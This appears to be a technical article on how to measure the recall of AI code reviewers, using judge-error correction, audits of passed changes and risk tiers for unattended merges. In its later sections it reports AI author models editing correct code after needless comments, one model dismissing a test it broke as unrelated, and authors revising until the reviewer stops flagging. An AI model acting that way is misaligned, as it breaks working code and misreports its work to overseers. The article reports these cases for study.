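If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, an observed hit rate of 0.40 corresponds to a true recall of 0.1 / 0.6, or 16.7%. For example, if the reviewer found 10 of 60 defects, the judge would credit 9 of them and wrongly credit 15 of the 50 the reviewer missed, for a total of 24 out of 60, or 40%.

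Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and note that the raw score can be too high or too low. With the error rates above, the raw score is too high when true recall is under 75% and too low when it is over 75%.

The correction works badly with a poor judge. If *q0* and *q1* add up to 1, the judge credits found and missed defects equally often, so its score does not depend on recall. A judge that credits 96% of found defects and withholds credit for only 25% of missed ones is not much better. If the reviewer's recall doubled from 30% to 60%, this judge's hit rate would rise only from 81% to 88%. The correction would also magnify any chance error in the hit rate almost fivefold.

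### How many human labels the correction needs

The judge's sensitivity and specificity have to come from a calibration sample, a set of defects for which both the judge and human readers have decided whether the reviewer found each one. These estimates add uncertainty to the recall estimate. Suppose the judge credits the reviewer with finding 40% of 200 test defects, and the calibration sample contains 100 other defects that a reviewer found and 100 that it missed. If the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity are again 0.9 and 0.7, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval for true recall of 0% to about 33%. An interval that ignores the judge's errors would run from 33% to 47% and exclude the corrected estimate of 16.7%.

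The team would have done better to use those 200 human decisions to match the 200 test defects by hand. If engineers had done so and found a recall of 17%, the 95% confidence interval would have been about 12% to 22%.

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge is the better choice for a fixed number of human labels, assuming the judge can score an unlimited number of further cases. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. At 90%, the judge is better only when true recall is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on a benchmark of chatbot preferences was good enough, although one judge was on an easier benchmark.

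A judge can still reduce the reading if engineers check its verdicts on the test. In the example, it credited the reviewer with catching 80 of the 200 defects. Suppose engineers read all 80 and confirm 30, then read a random 60 of the 120 uncredited defects and find 2 that the reviewer did catch. That implies about 4 catches among the 120, so the reviewer caught about 34 of the 200 defects, a recall of 17%. The engineers make 140 decisions instead of 200, and the estimate is nearly as precise.

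Prediction-powered inference is a more general way of combining many judge verdicts with a few human labels. It takes the judge's hit rate on the whole test and adds the difference between the human and judge hit rates on a labelled sample (human minus judge). Suppose the judge counts 40% of 1,000 defects as found. In a random sample of 200 of them, the judge counts 42% as found and engineers count 18%. The difference is −24 points, so the estimate is 16%. This works however bad the judge is, but a worse judge makes the estimate less precise.

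The labelled sample must resemble the rest of the test. Suppose the team uses an old sample in which the reviewer found half of the defects, and the judge again has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge counts 60% of the defects in that sample as found, which is 10 points too many. Subtracting 10 points from a hit rate of 40% gives 30%, but the correct rate is 16.7%. The formula based on sensitivity and specificity still gives 16.7%, because it doesn't depend on the share of defects found in the labelled sample.

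*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this advantage in an experiment where that share varied. The formula's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while a method that converts a judge's numerical scores into estimates had a bias of up to 14 points. When the sample did match the test, the score-based method needed far fewer human labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for when human labels are scarce. It estimates the judge's error rates and the quantity of interest together, restricting the error rates to a range that the labelled data make plausible. This adds a little bias but makes the estimates more stable, and it reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives tested. Estimating separately for cases where the judge was more or less confident reduced the error by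 up to about 30%.

### When the judge's errors differ between reviewers

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two reviewers is riskier than measuring one, because a correction that suits one system may not suit the other. If the judge's error rates are the same for both reviewers, the raw scores still rank them correctly but understate the gap. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 12.

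The judge's error rates can differ between reviewers simply because their reviews differ in length. Suppose reviewers A and B both have a true recall of 30%, but A writes two comments per change and B writes ten. The judge credits 90% of real catches and wrongly matches 3% of unrelated comments. A's measured recall is then 31% and B's is 45%. If the team corrects B's score using the specificity it measured on A's reviews, the result is 47%, which is even further from the true 30%.

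Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, looked for this problem in a study that compared prompts rather than code reviewers. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer classified each answer by whether it made an unsupported claim. The scorer had an F1 score of 0.916 overall, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. With only 48 answers per prompt, chance could explain some of that spread, and the reference labels came from another AI model. Still, on 300 matched cases, the difference between two prompts was 9.3 points using the scorer's labels and 2.3 points using the reference labels.

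Crayton also tried correcting each prompt's score separately. In one comparison, this reduced the difference between two prompts from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Directly labelling the same cases under both prompts gave a difference of 7.0, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. A team comparing two code reviewers should have people check both on the same defects. If it corrects each reviewer's score separately instead, it will need a large calibration sample for each.

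### Validating the judge before publishing a recall figure

If a test has only a few hundred defects, engineers may be able to match them all by hand. For a larger test, a team can validate its judge as follows.

1. Write the matching rule before seeing any results. A reasonable rule is that a comment matches if it identifies the faulty behaviour or its cause clearly enough that acting on it would remove the defect. Include difficult examples, such as the empty-token comment.

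2. Fix the judge's model, prompt and settings, and rerun it when it fails to give a usable answer. Jain and colleagues had no usable verdict in 9.7% of cases. Repairing most of these cut the largest error of their majority vote from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points.

3. Pair each review with a labelled defect from a different change. Every match is then false, so this gives a false-match rate without any human labelling. Real near misses are harder to reject than these mismatched pairs, so the true rate is probably higher.

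4. For each reviewer, have two engineers independently check the credited defects and a random sample of the uncredited ones. Hide the judge's verdict and the reviewer's name from them. If the engineers often disagree, clarify the rule and start again with fresh cases.

5. Calculate recall, sensitivity and specificity separately for each reviewer. If the engineers read all the credited defects but only half of the uncredited ones, count each uncredited one twice.

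6. When comparing reviewers, use the same defects for both and let the human labels decide. Check whether the difference survives a stricter prompt and a judge from another developer.

7. Publish the raw and corrected recall with an interval, along with the judge's error rates, its prompt and the average number of comments per change. Repeat the human check whenever the judge, its prompt or the reviewer changes.

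## Estimating recall on live changes by auditing what passed

A reference set, the fixed collection of changes and labelled defects on which a team scores its reviewer, measures recall only on the defects it contains. An organisation's current changes may contain harder defects or a different mix, especially if it has switched to a newer author model since it built the set. The reviewer's logs don't show how many defects it missed, so to estimate recall on current changes, a team can draw a random sample of the changes that the reviewer passed and examine them more thoroughly than the reviewer did. The number of defects found gives a rough estimate of how many the reviewer missed.

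### From a sample to a recall figure

Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 changes in a month and flags 1,000, and engineers confirm that 900 of the flags are right. A program picks 300 of the 9,000 passed changes at random, and auditors find a defect in 6 of them, or 2%. If that rate holds for all the passed changes, about 180 of them are defective. The reviewer then caught 900 of about 1,080 defective changes, a recall of 83%.

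A different sample of 300 could easily have contained 3 defective changes, or 10. With 6 defective changes in 300, the 95% interval for the share of passed changes that are defective runs from 0.74% to 4.3%. That means 66 to 387 missed changes, and recall between about 70% and 93%.

| Defective changes found in 300 | Estimated missed | Estimated recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 91% | 78% to 98% |
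| 6 | 180 | 83% | 70% to 93% |
| 12 | 360 | 71% | 59% to 83% |

If the auditors find no defects, estimated recall is 100%, but the reviewer may still have missed dozens of defective changes. When an audit of *n* changes finds no defects, the defect rate among passed changes is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 changes that is 1%, or about 90 missed changes, so recall is at least about 91%. For 30 changes it is 10%, and recall could be as low as 50%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who evaluate their own system and report only the estimate have an incentive to take small samples, because a small sample is less likely to contain a miss.

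The usual plus-or-minus formula for an interval also works badly when the sample contains few misses. For one system in a 2009 contest for legal search tools, it gave an upper limit of 107% for recall. Webber instead recommends a simulation that repeatedly draws plausible numbers of defects in the flagged and passed groups from a beta-binomial distribution, then takes the middle 95% of the resulting recall values. In the example, this gives about 71% to 92%, close to the range above.

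### Verification bias and its correction

Engineers examined 1,300 changes and found 906 defective, of which the reviewer had flagged 900. Recall calculated from these changes alone would be 99%. This is too high because engineers examined every flagged change but only one in 30 of the passed ones.

The error is called verification bias, and it is common in medicine because doctors give the definitive test mostly to patients whose screening result was positive. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It applies the defect rate among the examined members of each group to the whole group:

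recall = F × a / (F × a + P × b)

For code review, estimated recall is *Fa* / (*Fa* + *Pb*), where *F* and *P* are the numbers of flagged and passed changes, and *a* and *b* are the shares of each found defective among those examined. In the example, this is 1,000 × 0.9 / (1,000 × 0.9 + 9,000 × 0.02), or 83%.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a medical example in which 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 and find disease in 50, then biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Correcting for the patients who weren't biopsied gives an estimated 67 cases among all the abnormal scans and 50 among all the normal ones, so the scan's estimated sensitivity is only 57%.

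The correction assumes that who gets examined depends only on the test result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that estimates can be wrong when doctors also use other information about patients to decide whom to refer. Engineers do something similar when they recheck changes that worry them. Suppose they pick 300 worrying changes from the 9,000 that passed and find defects in 30. Applying that 10% to all 9,000 would give 900 missed changes and a recall of 50%, but the unexamined changes are probably safer than the ones the engineers chose. Picking the 300 at random avoids this problem.

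### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers face the same problem in litigation, where each side must hand over the documents relevant ("responsive") to the other's requests. The collections are often too large to read, so lawyers use search terms or a trained classifier to find the responsive documents. The documents they don't select form the "null set". A court decision quoted by the law firm Sidley describes an elusion test, in which the party producing the documents reviews a random sample from the null set. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is responsive.

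The decision came from a patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL over neck-worn fans. According to the text on FindLaw, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two more responsive documents. That elusion rate of 0.08% implies about 490 responsive documents in the whole null set, with a 95% range of roughly 60 to 1,780.

The recall implied by 490 missed documents depends on how many the search found. If it found 5,000, its recall was about 91%, but if it found 500, its recall was about 50%. Similarly, a code reviewer that flagged nothing, in a codebase where 2% of changes were defective, would have an elusion rate of 2% and a recall of zero. The reviewer in the earlier example has the same elusion rate but a recall of 83%, so a team that reports only how few defects it found among passed changes hasn't reported recall.

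*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, describes another way an elusion sample can overstate recall and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified. In code review, the auditors would check some of the flagged changes too. If engineers confirmed 900 flags but only 720 meet the auditors' stricter definition of a defect, recall is 720 out of 900, or 80%.

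The check on flagged changes is also easier, because the engineer can see from the reviewer's comment where to look. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks more accurate than it is when positive results get a better reference test than negative ones. A team can reduce this effect by mixing flagged and passed changes in the audit and showing the engineer the version of each that the reviewer saw, without the reviewer's comments.

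e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes *City of Rockford*, in which a judge required an elusion test even though the parties had agreed to search by keyword. The judge found the burden proportionate.

### How many changes to audit

The most direct way to measure recall is to audit a random sample of all changes, flagged and passed, and calculate the share of defective ones that the reviewer caught. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) estimates that a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 400 responsive documents, and recommends using elusion to avoid having to find that many. In the code example, where 10.8% of changes are defective, auditors would need to check about 3,700 changes to find 400 defective ones.

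Auditing passed changes takes less work because engineers have already checked the flags, but getting a narrow range for recall still takes more than 300 audits. Estimating recall to within about 5 points requires finding about 30 misses. If 2% of passed changes are defective, the team would have to audit 1,500 of them, and finding 30 defective ones would give a range of 78% to 88%.

Vendors of legal search tools often describe a sample as having a "margin of error of ±5%". *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that this means only a random sample of 385. The margin applies to the share of responsive documents, not to recall. If a team audits 385 passed changes in the example and finds 8 defective ones, the range for recall is still about 71% to 92%.

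The stability of the corrected estimate depends more on the number of misses found than on the number of cases examined. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single false negative would have lowered it to 70%. The estimate was much more stable in a study of heart scans that found 32 false negatives. Its sensitivity would have been 68% with 25 false negatives and 62% with 40.

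An accurate estimate therefore requires more auditing as defects get rarer. Suppose that the author model improves until, in 10,000 changes, the reviewer rightly flags 90 and misses 18, with 9,900 passed. Its recall is still 83%, but a random sample of 300 passed changes has a 58% chance of containing no defects. A clean sample would now show only that recall is at least 48%, because up to 1% of the passed changes, or 99, could still be defective. Even auditing every passed change in the month would find at most 18 misses.

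Audits are slow as well. Help Net Security reports that researchers in a study by Forescout, a security company, spent about 80 hours validating 312 possible vulnerabilities in networking software, or about 15 minutes each. They started with candidates, whereas an auditor of a passed change has to search for a defect that may not exist. At two hours per change, 300 audits would take 600 hours, and 1,500 would take one engineer about a year and a half.

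A team can spread this work over several months and pool the results, as long as the reviewer's model and settings stay the same. If the team replaces the reviewer every few weeks, it may have to accept a wide range for the recall estimate.

Fixed reference sets have sampling error too. For a recall of *r* on *n* separate defects, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

A recall of 33% on 174 changes, the size of CR-Bench-v2, has a range of about 26% to 40%. If a reviewer catches 11 of 21 defects, its recall is 52%, with a range of roughly 30% to 74%. These ranges cover only the chance involved in drawing the defects from a larger population of similar ones, not the difference between that population and the team's current changes. That difference is why a live audit can be worth doing even if its range is wider.

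### Sampling risky changes more heavily

A team usually has some idea of which passed changes are more likely to be defective, such as those that affect payments or permissions, or those where one agent raised a problem and the others voted it down. The team can audit a larger share of these changes without distorting the estimate if it estimates the defects in each group separately. If 1,000 of the 9,000 passed changes are high-risk, for example, the team estimates the number of defects in those 1,000 and in the other 8,000, then adds the two estimates.

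| Group | Passed | Audited | Found defective | Changes each find represents | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Low risk | 8,000 | 200 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 9,000 | 300 | 12 | | 180 |

The estimate is again 180 missed changes and a recall of 83%. If the team ignored the groups and applied the overall rate of 12 in 300 to all 9,000 passed changes, it would get 360 missed changes and a recall of 71%.

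In Crayton, the automatic scorer had an F1 score of 0.916 on a balanced sample but only 0.669 on one enriched with difficult cases. The enriched sample was good for finding failures, but without weights it would give a misleading estimate of the scorer's accuracy in the full study.

Splitting the sample this way also makes the estimate somewhat more precise. With the defect rates in the table, the gain is equivalent to about 90 additional audits. It would be larger if the risk labels separated defective from sound changes more sharply.

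Auditing very few low-risk changes can leave most of the uncertainty in place. If the team audited only 50 of the 8,000 and found no defects, up to about 480 could still be defective. Together with the 100 estimated misses in the high-risk group, these could bring recall down to 61%. If the team audits no low-risk changes, it can't estimate recall for all its changes.

### When the auditors miss defects too

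The recall estimate of 83% assumes that the auditors found every defective change among the 300 they checked. If they found only 60% of them, the 6 they found imply that the sample contained 10. The estimated number of missed changes then rises to 300, and recall falls to 75%. The 95% range falls to about 58% to 89%, which still treats the 60% as exact.

One way to estimate the auditors' detection rate is to include some correctly flagged changes in the audit without the reviewer's comments. If the auditors find the defect in 30 out of 50 of these changes, their rate is 60%, with a range of about 46% to 72%. This uncertainty alone would put recall between 70% and 78%.

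The auditors' true detection rate is probably lower, because the defects the reviewer missed are likely to be harder to find than those it caught. If the auditors find only 40% of the missed defects, recall is 67%. Having two auditors examine the same changes allows a capture-recapture estimate, with the usual weakness that both may overlook the same defects. A team without a good estimate of its auditors' detection rate should describe its result as recall on the defects its audit can find.

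False alarms by auditors cause the opposite error. If they wrongly call 1% of sound changes defective, about 3 of the 6 misses in the example are not real. Webber warns that such errors can greatly inflate the estimate when defects are rare. The formula that Lee and colleagues use for imperfect judges corrects for both kinds of error. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%, it gives a miss rate of 1.7% and a recall of about 86%.

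However, the correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If auditors wrongly flag 2% of sound changes instead of 1%, the corrected estimate of defects the reviewer missed falls to zero. A safer approach is to remove false alarms by requiring a failing test, a reproduced failure or a second engineer's confirmation for every defect in the audit. The team then needs to correct only for the defects that auditors miss.

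### What a thorough audit involves

An audit that only repeats the reviewer's work, for example by having another model read the diff, will miss many of the same defects. The auditors should start from what the change was supposed to do, write tests for it and run the program in conditions like those in production. For the job scheduler in Vagabond Research's study, this would mean starting two copies and checking whether a customer was charged twice.

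A change can pass its tests and still be unsound. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that project maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written contributions in METR's study and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests. Many objections concerned code quality, but in a meaningful share of cases the code didn't fix the problem.

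People who know the codebase therefore need to read the change as well. Two engineers who weren't involved in writing it can examine it without seeing each other's notes or the reviewer's verdict, and then settle their disagreements. The team should decide beforehand which problems count as defects and apply the same definition to flagged and passed changes. Otherwise the auditors may count every minor flaw in a passed change as a miss, while the engineers who check flags count only serious bugs as catches.

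Some defects appear only after release. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) notes that some problems show up under production traffic or when code interacts with other services. A team can follow the 300 audited changes for three months and count as defective any change it traces a failure to. If it finds two more defective changes, the total in the audit rises to 8, the estimated number of missed changes rises to 240, and estimated recall falls to 79%.

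Failures in passed changes outside the sample are also useful, but they need to be counted separately. Suppose 40 of the 9,000 passed changes have already caused failures before the team draws its sample. The team can count those 40 as known misses and sample from the other 8,960. If it instead treated them as misses found in a random sample of 300 and multiplied by 30, it would wrongly count 1,200 misses.

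### GitHub's estimate from further human review

GitHub estimates recall on live changes with much less work. According to Help Net Security, it measures how much human review is still needed after its AI reviewer finishes. When GitHub combined several runs of the model into one review in Copilot's Lite tier, recall by this measure rose 13.6% relative to the version then in production.

The method uses work that people do anyway and covers current changes, and the results of a large experiment are unlikely to be due to chance. GitHub's tests of its Lite and Balanced tiers, for example, covered 1.4 million pull requests. The improvement in Lite also appeared on ReviewBench, whose labels come partly from sources other than the people reviewing the live changes.

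But the measure leaves out issues that both the AI and people missed, as does any recall calculated only from what the two found. If measured recall is 67% and people found only half of what the AI missed, true recall is 50%.

A change in how carefully people read can also look like a change in the AI reviewer. If measured recall was 50% before GitHub's experiment, a relative increase of 13.6% would bring it to 56.8%. The same increase would appear if the AI stayed the same and people found 24% fewer additional issues. Randomly assigning pull requests to the old and new versions would make the two groups of human reviewers similar at the start, but people may read less carefully once they see a longer or more convincing AI review.

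This could also affect comparisons between Copilot's tiers. According to Help Net Security, GitHub estimates that Lite caught 57% of issues, Balanced 61% and Max, the most thorough tier, 67%. If these estimates also rely on human review, and people find half of the issues Balanced missed but only 30% of those Max missed, true recall would be 44% for Balanced and 38% for Max, reversing their order.

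The tiers may also have reviewed different kinds of changes. GitHub tested Max on 30,000 reviews, all internal to GitHub and Microsoft, whereas its tests of the other two tiers included external pull requests. For ordinary use, GitHub's *Copilot code review effort levels are generally available* (2026) recommends Lite for straightforward changes and Balanced for those that need deeper analysis. Comparing the tiers' recall fairly would require running them on the same changes or assigning changes to them at random.

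GitHub's measure is better suited to comparing versions than to estimating how many defects a reviewer misses. It also doesn't work for changes that merge without human approval, where measured recall would always be 100%. To check the measure, a team could regularly audit a random sample of the changes that the AI and any human reviewers passed, including those that no human read.

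## Using a recall estimate to decide what merges without a human

Once a team has estimated recall, it can also estimate how many defective changes get past the reviewer:

escaped defects = changes × prevalence × (1 − recall)

Anthropic's monorepo gets 30,000 changes a day. If 2% of them, or 600, are defective, a reviewer with 33% recall lets 402 defective changes through, and one with 90% recall lets 60 through. If 10% were defective, the reviewer with 90% recall would let 300 through, so high recall alone doesn't make it safe to merge changes without a human.

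Some of these escapes would also get past a person. A team that is thinking of dropping human approval therefore needs a narrower figure:

extra escapes = changes × prevalence × (1 − recall) × human recall on the reviewer's misses

Suppose people would catch half of what the reviewer misses. Dropping human approval for all 30,000 changes would then let through 201 more defects a day with the weaker reviewer and 30 with the stronger one. Preventing them would take the 5,000 hours of reading a day calculated earlier, or 25 hours per defect with the weaker reviewer and 167 with the stronger one. A team wouldn't spend that long preventing a misspelt label, but it might to prevent a bug that charges thousands of customers twice.

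### Recall on the defects that matter

Suppose 540 of the 600 defects are minor, 50 are serious and 10 are critical.

| | Minor caught | Serious caught | Critical caught | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 540 of 540 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Reviewer B | 143 of 540 | 45 of 50 | 10 of 10 | 33% |

Reviewer B is much safer, despite its lower overall recall. Real reviewers' recall varies less with severity, but Pereira and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, after revising its reviews, caught 46% of high-severity defects and 27% of medium ones. Recall also varies by defect type. In *CR-Bench* (2026), the first version of their benchmark, none of the four reviewers caught any memory defects. The set probably contains few of these, and they usually show up only when the program runs. A team whose code is prone to them needs a run-time check, whatever the reviewer's overall recall.

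A team should therefore calculate escapes separately for each severity and type. The figure for critical defects will usually be imprecise because there are so few of them. If the AI reviewer catches 9 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 55% to nearly 100%. This uncertainty is a good reason to have a person review any code where a critical defect could occur.

### Risk tiers

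The Claude Code team decides what merges without a human one change at a time. A classifier reads each change and assigns it to one of three tiers, which @IT describes as follows.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated review and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching and system prompts | One |
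| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can still flag a change for human review when the tier doesn't require it. Changes to some paths always need human review, including billing, the auto-updater and the files that control automated tests. According to paddo, an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

The classifier can make mistakes too, so it needs its own recall figure, the share of seriously defective changes that it sends to a person. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, Meta's system for reviewing and merging low-risk changes without human approval. The paper gives the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one,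 but 40% of the incident-causing changes would go unflagged. If the AI reviewer caught half of these, 20% of all incident-causing changes would merge without any person reading them.

Meta adds several safeguards. RADAR's AI reviewer can approve a change only if it places every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing dead code or adding logging, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Finding no problems isn't enough. Some automated changes come from runbooks, which are prewritten prompts for particular tasks. A runbook's changes can merge unattended only after it has gone 60 days without an incident, and Meta limits how many of them can merge per day. Human reviewers handle code subject to financial-reporting rules.

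RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. But RADAR handles changes selected for low risk, so these rates could be low even if its AI reviewer caught nothing, and Adams and colleagues don't claim a causal effect. Domain experts also examined the incidents and, according to a footnote that is more relevant to the decision, apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This suggests that human approval would have prevented few incidents in this tier, although the experts examined only defects that surfaced as incidents.

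### What human reviewers catch

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) inserted 48 issues into small programs and had 29 developers review the programs. Working alone, the developers found a median of 50% of the issues in a program. Most of the issues concerned maintainability, so recall on functional bugs could be quite different.

Human recall also depends heavily on what people are looking for. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 developers reviewed 160 lines of code with two security flaws. Of the 33 who were not asked to look for security problems, one (3%) noticed that the program could write passwords to a log, and seven (21%) noticed an outdated method of protecting them. Among those who were asked, the figures were 46% and 62%. File order can also matter. In *First Come First Served* (2022), reviewers were less likely to find one of two defects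 when its file came last.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. It cites research at Microsoft concluding that human reviews rarely catch deep logic errors and are mainly valuable for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. But a human reviewer with low recall is still useful if they catch defects the AI misses, so the case for removing people depends on how often they miss the same defects as the AI.

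Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence on this. Some of the developers started from a GPT-4 review, which had found 42% of the inserted issues on average. Finding half of the rest would have brought them to 71%. Because they mostly looked at the lines the AI had commented on, their median was 50%, the same as without the AI. They added roughly 8 points, or about a seventh of what the AI had missed. At that rate, people reading all 30,000 changes would catch about 55 of the weaker reviewer's 402 misses instead of 201, and would spend about 90 hours for each one caught. GPT-4 is an old model, but a better one could make people even less inclined to search for themselves. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has submitted their own.

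### Assisting reviewers or gating merges

Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should "assist human reviewers, not gate merges", because the best systems they tested catch only about a third of known defects. This seems to conflict with the Claude Code team's practice, but low recall is an argument only against letting an agent allow a merge when it finds nothing. Whether to let it block a merge when it finds a problem depends mainly on precision.

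The case against merging a change whenever the reviewer flags nothing is that the systems tested on CR-Bench-v2 missed two-thirds of the known defects, which developers later had to fix. Most of those systems were single models reading a diff, and Anthropic's reviewer may well do better. According to O'Reilly, Cat Wu described its recall as very high, but the article gives no number, so outsiders can't put it into the formula.

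The case for merging changes without a human rests partly on the other safeguards Wang describes, such as tests, a separate security review and fast rollback. If the safeguards after the reviewer stopped 80% of the 402 escapes before they reached the public, about 80 would remain. But a team can't assume a figure like 80%, because the defects a reviewer misses may also be hard for tests to catch. Rollback can restore a broken menu in minutes, but it can't undo harm such as leaked passwords.

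Human review, the alternative to unattended merging, may also be a weaker check than it sounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and human involvement often meant steering the agent rather than independently checking its code. According to O'Reilly, the human reviewer of most changes at Anthropic skims for design problems and assumes that the code works. Such a review can improve the design, but the team shouldn't rely on it to catch defects that the grading model missed.

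Pereira and colleagues' advice is therefore a sensible default for ordinary and high-risk changes, but it is too broad because it also covers low-risk ones. A recall of 33% may be enough to merge a wording change behind a feature flag without a human, because a reviewer would add little and the team can reverse a mistake. Billing code still needs human approval even at 90% recall, and the approver should have specific failures to look for.

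### False alarms and harmful repairs

A team can usually raise recall by running more agents or accepting less certain findings. Wu told O'Reilly that Anthropic chose its setting after plotting the number of agents and thoroughness of the review against the number of bugs recalled. Her team concluded that the extra robustness cost relatively little.

Such a plot also needs a curve for false alarms. Suppose 2% of 10,000 changes are defective, and a more thorough setting raises recall from 60% to 80% but lowers specificity from 98% to 95%. It catches 40 more defective changes and wrongly flags 294 more sound ones, or about seven extra false alarms per extra catch. If 10% of the changes were defective, the same setting would produce 1.35 extra false alarms per extra catch. A team might reasonably use the thorough setting for payments code and one with fewer false alarms for documentation.

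When the author is an AI model, a needless comment can also lead to a needless edit. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, responded to GitHub Copilot's reviews of five clean pull requests. Each model edited the code in 12 of its 15 runs.

These edits can break working code, even when the comment was reasonable. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus correctly fixed how a web browser reads colours. The reviewer asked for more tests. Claude Sonnet added them but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test, and then dismissed the failure as unrelated. In a controlled experiment, the reviewer raised issues in 8 of 15 correct patches, and the repairs broke one of them.

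One patch in eight is far too small a sample for a reliable rate, but it shows what could happen when defects are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are defective, the reviewer catches 12, and the author repairs them all. If the reviewer also comments on 98 of the sound changes and the author breaks one in eight of those, about 12 sound changes become defective. The review would then leave about as many defective changes as before, even though its recall was 60%.

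Imbue found that shorter comments helped. Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when it received the full review and 19 when it received a summary. Letting Sonnet skip repairs it wasn't confident about eliminated the worst failures. A team should rerun its tests after every repair. It should also include sound changes in its validation and count how many the author breaks.

### When a validation expires

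A recall figure is out of date once the author model changes, so the team should audit a new sample of changes that the grader passed before relying on the figure again.

Overall recall can also fall when the mix of changes shifts. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave. The AI reviewers raised 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, compared with 20% to 32% for single tools on source code in another benchmark. If a reviewer catches 30% of problems in code and 3% in instruction files, and the share of problems in instruction files rises from 5% to 40%, its overall recall falls from 29% to 19%. These files also look like documentation, so a carelessly designed classifier could put them in the low-risk tier.

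A team should also retest its reviewer after changing the model, prompt or voting rule. The Claude Code team runs its reviewer every day on a set of code changes that caused incidents or had to be reverted, and again whenever it changes the reviewer's prompt, tools or model. According to paddo, it drops any change to the reviewer that doesn't raise the score. This is good practice, but repeated selection on one set inflates the measured recall. If a team tries 20 prompts that all have a true recall of 60% on 200 defects, the best could score about 66% by luck. The team should set some defects aside and use them only to measure the recall it reports.

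The least obvious problem is that an author model may keep revising until the reviewer has no more comments, which gives the reviewer several chances to miss the same defect. If the reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing a defect each time and the author's repairs never fix it, the chance that at least one of five reviews misses it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and the author needs only one clean review to merge. The Claude Code team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink, which would lower the figure to 78%. Repeated reviews can also find defects that the first one missed, so the overall effect could go either way, and the team has to measure recall on the versions that merge.

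A reasonable schedule for repeating the validation is as follows.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before any change to the reviewer | Score it on labelled defects and sound changes |
| When the author model or the mix of changes shifts | Audit a new random sample, and require human approval until the results are in |
| Every month | Audit some of the changes that merged without a person, and pool the months in which nothing important changed |
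| Every quarter | Add recent escaped defects to the reference set, and recheck the scoring judge and the risk classifier |
| After a serious incident or a jump in reverts | Restore human approval in the affected tier until the team knows the cause |

The last step could be automatic. @IT reports that the Claude Code team doesn't yet have such a circuit breaker, and that its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person.

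### What a published recall figure should state

A reader needs enough detail to judge whether a recall figure applies to their own code. The examples here are invented and mostly build on the earlier audit of 300 passed changes.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | Model version, prompt, tools, effort setting and voting rule |
| Author and period | One named author model, 1 to 30 September |
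| Changes and coverage | 10,000 changes, all reviewed, with no failed runs |
| Definition of a defect | Wrong behaviour introduced by the change; style excluded |
| Source of labels | Engineers checked all 1,000 flagged changes and a random 300 of the 9,000 that passed |
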